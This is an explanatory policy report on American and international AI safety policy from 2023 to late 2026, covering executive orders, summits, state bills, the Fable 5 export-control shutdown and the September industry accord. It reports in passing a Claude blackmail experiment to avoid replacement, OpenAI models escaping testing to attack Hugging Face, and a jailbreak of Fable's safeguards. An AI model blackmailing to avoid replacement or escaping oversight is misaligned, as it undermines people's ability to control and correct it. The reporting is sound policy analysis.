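According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the best then available, so they didn't apply to a new model slightly worse than a rival's. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect, but nobody could penalise a company that broke them. Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable" and noted that on the most serious dangers the companies had mostly agreed to pay attention. Eight more companies signed in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a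 bridge to government action.

The fact sheet does not mention extinction or loss of control. Its examples are biosecurity, cybersecurity, fraud, bias and privacy, and its account of the preparations includes a meeting with civil rights and labour leaders as well as one with AI experts. The scope of the commitments is better evidence that the warnings had influence. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the White House had explicitly targeted frontier models. Someone whose main concern was biased hiring software would hardly have asked for promises that exempted every product on the market, though that exemption also suited the companies.

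### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, was the first American measure of this period with legal force behind it. Its reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The text is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Until the Commerce Department chose other limits, the duty applied to three things:

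- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any data centre that could in theory do 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

At full capacity, a data centre of the size in the third number would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the first number, 10^26 operations. At 40% of capacity, it would take about a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of 10^26 operations, so that threshold, like the companies' promises, was meant for the next generation of models. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a small model that designs viruses could be more dangerous than a large one that writes text.

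Developers had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, how they protected it, who held the finished model, and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of large data centres had to report where they were and how much computing power they had. The rules didn't require anyone to get permission. A company that found its model could help make a pathogen had to report the result, but the duty didn't stop it from releasing the model.

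ChatGPT's popularity does not easily explain two details of the order. The order defined a dangerous model to include one that could evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". It also required companies to report tests of whether a model could replicate itself, one of the examples Altman had given Kennedy in May. The drafting history also suggests an influence other than ChatGPT's popularity. Politico reported in December 2023 that researchers from RAND had helped with the order's reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI.

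Still, the reporting duty takes up only a few paragraphs of a very long order, most of which is about fraud, discrimination, workers, privacy, competition and attracting foreign talent. Biden's reasons also seem to have been mixed. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, had heard cloned voices, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. Reed said the film gave Biden plenty to worry about, even if he hadn't been worried before.

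In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required reports every quarter. It never finished it.

### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

Britain is the clearest case of a warning that led to a policy. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor, published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak put him in charge of a £100 million taskforce on advanced models. On October 26, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak quoted the statement on extinction in a speech and said that in the most extreme and unlikely case humanity could lose control of AI completely.

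Sunak also wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, which would give the country a role between the United States and the European Union, and he wanted AI companies to invest there. These motives help explain why Britain held a summit, but not why its subject was loss of control, since a summit on AI and growth would have attracted investors at least as well.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, November 1, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They resolved to study the risks together and to develop "respective" policies, which in practice left each government free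 to decide its own.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading companies that state bodies should test the next generation of models before release. The participants also backed a scientific report on the risks, led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records bolder ideas. Some participants wanted governments to presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Others wanted inspectors to test models during training, or an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants agreed to discuss these ideas again at later summits in South Korea and France.

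Britain turned Hogarth's taskforce into the world's first AI Safety Institute to do the testing. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither institute could require a company to provide a model, so both depended on voluntary access. They could report their findings to the company but could not delay a release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested a new model from each company before its release.

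Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Each would say in advance what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This resembles the presumption of danger from Bletchley, except that each company would set its own limit and judge whether it had stayed within it.

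### California's SB 1047

The first serious attempt to make such promises compulsory in the United States was a California bill, Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The bill had a direct link to the warnings, because one of its co-sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction.

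The final version applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would need a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have to consider whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would need an outside audit every year from 2026. They would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and employees who reported concerns would have legal protection.

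Opponents of the bill included OpenAI, Google, Meta, much of the venture capital industry and several Democratic members of Congress. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they were responsible for what others did with modified versions, and that universities and small firms would suffer. Wiener amended the bill to address part of this objection. The shutdown duty would not cover copies outside the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would become responsible for it. Companies that publish their models still faced some risk, because modifications costing less than $10 million can remove a model's safeguards.

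OpenAI argued that AI rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that the law would apply to any developer doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving their offices. OpenAI's position was consistent with Altman's testimony, which proposed a federal agency. But Altman had asked for licensing, which is stricter than anything in Wiener's bill, and by August 2024 Congress was not close to passing a licensing law.

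Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic was lukewarm and asked for changes, including tighter limits on when the state could sue a company before any harm had occurred. It got many of them, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a system would be used somewhere risky. He has a point about size, and it is stronger now that models improve so much through extra computation after their initial training. But it is an odd reason for a veto, because rejecting a bill that covered too few models meant covering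 none, and a broader bill would have hit the small firms that opponents said they wanted to protect.

Newsom had given a more straightforward reason on September 17, on stage at a software conference in San Francisco. He worried about a chilling effect, particularly on openly released models, and he didn't want California to lose its lead in AI. A year later, he signed Wiener's next bill, the narrower SB 53.

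### Former insiders testify

On the day of that conference, four former employees of leading technology companies testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI in February, thought AGI could be as little as three years away and that nobody knew how to make sure it would be safe, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Saunders asked for tests before and after release, a duty to share the results, and protection for whistleblowers.

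Helen Toner, who had been on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, told the senators that the leading companies treated AGI as an entirely serious goal. She said many people at these companies thought achieving it would be extraordinarily disruptive at the least and could lead to "literal human extinction". David Harris, formerly of Meta, said that the voluntary approach of 2023 had failed and that both safety teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed. Margaret Mitchell, who had objected to the pause letter, also testified and urged lawmakers to address gaps in companies' current practices.

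Hawley said these witnesses didn't have the same interest in "painting that rosy picture" as company executives. Blumenthal, who 16 months earlier had mistaken a remark about extinction for one about unemployment, said that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest predictions were one to three years. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, thought the hearing might have broken through where earlier ones had not. In *Silicon Valley Takes Artificial General Intelligence Seriously*, he cites the institute's July 2023 poll, in which 82% of Americans wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" with AI. Voters evidently sympathised, but few were choosing a president on that basis. Seven weeks after the hearing, they elected Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's order.

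### The order goes, and Paris changes the subject

The Republican platform of July 2024 called Order 14110 dangerous, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in a single order that cancelled 78 Biden-era documents. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records the revocation as item (ggg) in that order's list.

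Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". The order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and required them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). It also called for AI free from "ideological bias", which suggests the new administration disliked the parts of Biden's order about discrimination at least as much as the part about large models.

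The dates only partly support the usual explanation for the change, which is competition with China. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation, and the stock market fell a week later, as R1 alarmed American investors. R1 strengthened the case for a policy Trump had already chosen. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which Musk's company xAI released that February, about four weeks after the reporting duty had lapsed.

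The third summit took place in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. Its French hosts dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and didn't do enough on national security. France announced €109 billion of investment in AI. Bengio's group had finished the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley in time for the summit, but the delegates paid it little attention. Amodei called the event a missed opportunity.

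### New names for the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its work changed less than the new name suggested. In 2023 its remit had ranged from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control, but ministers now said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its research on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and gained a team on crime. Dropping bias while keeping loss of control went against the idea that talk of catastrophe was out of fashion. People who had feared in 2023 that extreme risks would crowd out present ones could cite this as an example, but the British government's wish to please Washington is at least as likely a cause.

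The American institute's director left in February 2025, and in June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that for far too long people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would still test models by agreement with their developers, mainly for risks to national security, but it would also evaluate foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign rules on American companies.

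Some of the old concerns survived under the new names. Trump's action plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, but it also recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems and directed the renamed center to evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks. Companies no longer had any duty to take part.

### AGI comes up in a hearing about China

On June 25, 2025, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a Transformer newsletter published that week, quotes several members talking about losing control of AI. That was an unlikely subject for a committee whose job is to help America compete with China.

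Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and announced a bill called the AGI Safety Act. Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether the world could then face an AI that no country controlled. Neal Dunn, a Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran, asked about AI that automates AI research. Dusty Johnson, also a Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Seth Moulton proposed something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

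These members understood the argument much better than the senators of May 2023 had, and they had evidently learned some of it from experiments and expert testimony. Tokuda saw rivalry with China as a reason to worry more, since a Chinese laboratory could lose control of a system just as an American one could. But the committee was still just as keen to beat China, and in the same week Congress was considering whether to bar the states from regulating AI for ten years.

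### The attempt to bar state AI laws

The House had passed such a ban by a single vote in May 2025, as part of Trump's budget bill. Senate rules allow only budget matters in such a bill, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband internet. Transformer explains that the effect depended on how much money states would risk by keeping their AI laws. If they risked their share of the whole $42.5 billion programme, hardly any could afford to keep them. If they risked only their share of a new $500 million fund, about 1% as much, California and New York might decide that regulating AI was worth the cost.

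A group with funding from Meta planned to spend at least $1 million on ads supporting the ban. Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, opposed it in the Washington Post, and Republican senators including Hawley, Rand Paul and Marsha Blackburn asked their leader to remove it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

Fear of superintelligence played a small part in that result. Blackburn, who led the final push, represents Tennessee, which has a law to protect musicians against AI imitations of their voices. At the May 2023 hearing where Altman called for a licensing agency, she had already asked whether OpenAI had trained its music software on Garth Brooks. Other opponents cared about children's safety or the right of states to govern themselves. Their coalition preserved the states' power to regulate frontier models, though many of its members had other aims.

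Supporters of the ban tried again in the autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed again. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order describes the United States as in a race with its adversaries, and 50 different sets of state rules as an obstacle to winning it. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some of their broadband money. He also asked his advisers, including David Sacks, to draft a federal law that would override state ones, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

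A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so companies still had to obey existing state laws unless a court or Congress intervened. The order could make states hesitate, but New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI developers, later that month.

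## How has the White House responded in 2026?

At the start of 2026 the Trump administration wanted government to stay out of AI companies' way. By the end of June it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third, although Congress had passed no law giving the administration control over releases.

The White House's approach began to change because of hacking. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company let only a handful of organisations use it. Mythos exposed tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. In May a letter from 35 members of Congress added to the pressure on the White House. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

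### The order Trump cancelled, then signed

In the spring Kevin Hassett, who runs the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to the law and policy site Just Security. The administration instead drafted an order for a much weaker, voluntary review. Trump pulled the draft in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in the race with China. Mowshowitz writes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that for several days lobbying by David Sacks, Elon Musk and others seemed to have stopped it. On June 2 Trump signed an almost identical order. The main change was to shorten the review period from 90 days to 30.

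Under the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, early access has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber-defence agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides.
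3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The text places the 30 days before release to the first outside partners, so the public could wait longer. The law firm King & Spalding instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release. The phrase "up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer could offer two days.

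All of this is optional for developers. Under Trump's order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. According to King & Spalding, the White House also posted that it was not overseeing AI models, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

President Biden's Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than a published amount of compute. Trump's order applies to models based on what they can do, which is a better guide to danger than their size, but the threshold is secret, so a company can't tell on its own whether it is covered. Hacking is also the only ability that counts, so the order would not cover a model that could help make a pathogen or automate AI research but was mediocre at hacking.

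Much of the rest of the order is about cyber defence. Officials had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities would get help with AI-enabled security tools. These measures would make sense whatever one thinks about AGI, because if AI can find thousands of flaws in a few weeks, defenders need to find them first.

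### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on June 9. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5, the same model with heavy safeguards, to the public. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan conversations and block anything that looks like hacking.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

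The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got round some of its safeguards. According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) gives in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the jailbreak made a cyberweapon possible, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

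Anthropic says the danger was small. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and argues that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The company later tested eight older models on the one flaw for which Fable had written a demonstration attack. All of them, including Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed the company in an open letter.

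On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical argument. It relies on its own tests, but these are specific enough for the government to refute, and officials have published no refutation. They may have had classified reasons.

Officials may also have had a grudge against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the military had been right to throw it out. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A grudge can't be the whole explanation, though, because two weeks after the shutdown officials also restricted OpenAI, with which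 they were on good terms.

Anthropic negotiated the return of its models. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fable returned on July 1.

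### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The legal basis for the shutdown is shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that immediately requires one company to get a licence to export something. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the letter cites. One covers military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country, and Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. The other is a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

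The larger problem is whether using Fable exports anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a French engineer in California a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, that would probably count as an export. But ordinary users only send questions and get answers, without ever seeing the weights. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

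Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A rival that collects enough answers can copy some of what the model can do without seeing the weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

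Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another route. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might itself count as technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all of Fable only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

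Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible" on June 15, before the letter was public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with access to the letter, is more doubtful and makes the stronger case. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if existing controls already covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

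### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

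OpenAI agreed reluctantly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, the company said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. That left it below the most serious level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

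### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner made the full argument two months earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. On this view, no single step creates a licence, but the steps work together. The June order gives companies a way to submit models, and the Fable shutdown shows what may happen to a company that resists. OpenAI then waits for approval, and the government grants it.

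This complaint comes from the right as well as the left. On June 26, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described a voluntary programme that had turned into involuntary preapproval.

The Commerce letter imposed an actual licence requirement for foreign users of two models. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. It could legally have refused, but it had just seen its closest rival lose its flagship product in an evening and would have understood the risk without being told. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June. It is less clear whether this has become a lasting system, because both episodes came before officials had finished the framework, and outsiders can't see how officials have used it since.

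The administration apparently completed the framework within days of its August 1 deadline, but does not plan to publish it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy notes that companies and the public don't know the thresholds, the timelines or how officials choose the approved organisations. Conner adds that outsiders don't know who may read the framework or whether participating companies can still share their models with foreign governments. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the policy on August 3, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release anything.

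Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the tests would help companies and attackers get around them. De Mooy responds that the government used to publish the key length at which export rules for encryption applied, but kept its methods for assessing the software classified. The NSA could similarly describe in public the hacking ability that triggers a review and keep its tests secret.

Conner worries that secrecy could allow favouritism. A president could let one political party use a powerful model before an election but not the other, or delay one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but without published rules it would be hard to find out.

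The White House has been clear only about what the framework leaves out. The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and officials specified that it does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Many of the best open models are Chinese, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. The government can therefore delay the release of an American model that is too good at hacking, while a Chinese model with the same ability could be free for anyone to download. Officials have considered separate restrictions on Chinese models but had not settled on any by August.

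### The September accord

Trump spent much of September resisting calls for regulation. After Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such concerns. He has repeatedly called the warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He also promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth and said the existing criminal and civil courts could deal with anything bad.

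On September 29 Trump had the industry's leaders to lunch at the White House, and they signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI. (El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* has Greg Brockman signing for OpenAI, while AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) has Sam Altman.)

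They promised four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

- controls during training and use that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking "in unintended ways"
- an internal team to make sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them
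- an independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The government can't enforce any of these standards. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories conceded only that it might make sense to write the four layers into law later, as AI changes.

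The accord gives outside auditors and boards more clearly defined roles than the promises companies made to Biden in 2023. But none of its four layers commits a company to publish its auditor's findings or to hold back a model that fails. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might pursue a company that falsely claimed to have been audited, but probably not one that skipped the audit and said nothing about it.

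On the day of the lunch, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. In White House documents, the phrase now means any AI, including a chatbot on a government website, and not superintelligence as researchers use the term.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*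 (2026), they have 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes the report due around February 1, 2027.

No one has announced any powers for the Force itself. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said it was unclear whether the new role would include setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Nothing the White House released in October gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. Its leaders do have powers through their own jobs. Clayton, for example, oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered. But none of the four leaders is from the Commerce Department, which has forced a company to withdraw its models.

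Kupor has talked as if the Force will do more than coordinate. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he told CNBC on October 12. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. Enforcement would presumably rely on existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, which he also mentioned.

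The White House gave the first deadlines on December 3, when members of the Force met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them from the White House's statement. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will set up alignment controls for its models. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance with the accord.

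These deadlines make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, but missing one carries no penalty. Somewhat oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they might audit against. The companies will choose the auditor and, as things stand, write the standards too, whereas an accountant checks a company's books against rules the company didn't write. A good auditor could still find a serious flaw, but a company could make the audit easy to pass by setting low standards.

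### Why the administration won't slow down

The administration's main argument against slowing AI development is competition with China. Asked about a slowdown, Kupor said there was "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would keep developing AI whatever America did, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Trump's worry about the race had already stopped the May draft. AP reports that he also sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market. He thinks existing law is enough, and his talk of a hoax suggests that he doesn't accept the danger.

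Kupor's point is a good objection to one company or country slowing down alone. But Amodei and the AI company employees mostly asked for a way for companies and countries to slow down together, and his point is a weaker objection to that.

Fear of China also explains why the same administration restricted releases. Officials justified the June controls by citing the risk that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models. If a model could help Chinese hackers, keeping it from foreigners looked like part of winning the race.

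A review before release barely slows research. If the government holds a model for 30 days, customers get it a month late, but the developer can keep using it to build the next one. Amodei's proposed wait, by contrast, would delay that internal use. An administration opposed to slowing AI could therefore accept control over releases without contradicting itself, at least on research.

Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. After the shutdown, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. European customers who lost access overnight have good reason to keep a second supplier, and no government can remotely switch off an open Chinese model.

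### Present hacking or future AGI?

Officials responded much more to present cyber risks than to forecasts of human-level AI. The June order is about "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not mention AGI or people losing control of AI, though Biden's order had counted the ability to evade human control as a danger. The complaint about Fable concerned software flaws, and GPT-5.6 alarmed officials because it resembled Mythos. When CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on June 30, he was talking about models that already existed.

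By September the concern had widened beyond the June measures, which mostly dealt with malicious people gaining access to AI that is good at hacking. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, and its promise that models won't hack "in unintended ways" deals with systems acting on their own. That would be a small-scale loss of control, closely matching what OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face. The December milestones go further in this direction, with controls on alignment. A review before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models when they escaped.

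The public warnings probably affected the timing of the accord. Trump first announced plans for a task force in September in response to calls for safeguards, during the weeks when Coxon resigned and Amodei asked for a slower pace. But the midterm elections were five weeks away when the companies signed, communities across the country were fighting new data centres, and 64% of Americans told an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast. Trump was calling the warnings a hoax, and the documents don't show which of these factors mattered most to him.

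Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, also a warning from an AI company, led to an executive order within two months. The warning concerned something the model could already do, and organisations with access could check it for themselves.

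## Why has the US Congress not passed a law?

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the safety bills for frontier models has become law. President Trump and most Republican leaders oppose binding limits, members disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones, and many Democrats preferred to wait for an election they expected to win.

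### What the bills would do

| Bill | What triggers it | Who decides | Can anyone stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Training above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer won't take part in testing |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Training above 10^26 operations | Commerce Department, with licensed private auditors | Only for "imminent catastrophic risk" |
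| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Training cost above $100 million, plus large revenue | Homeland Security Department | Yes, after an incident |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Advanced AI, and superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes, by a pause and a permanent ban |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Frontier models | Commerce Department, with government testers | Yes |
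| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Advanced models | Commerce Department, with private auditors | Yes, every release needs approval |

The oldest of these comes from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who led the Senate hearings of 2023. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the developer of a large enough model to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated could release its model even if it did badly in the tests. The department would also have about a year to draw up options for permanent oversight, including nationalisation if superintelligence looked likely.

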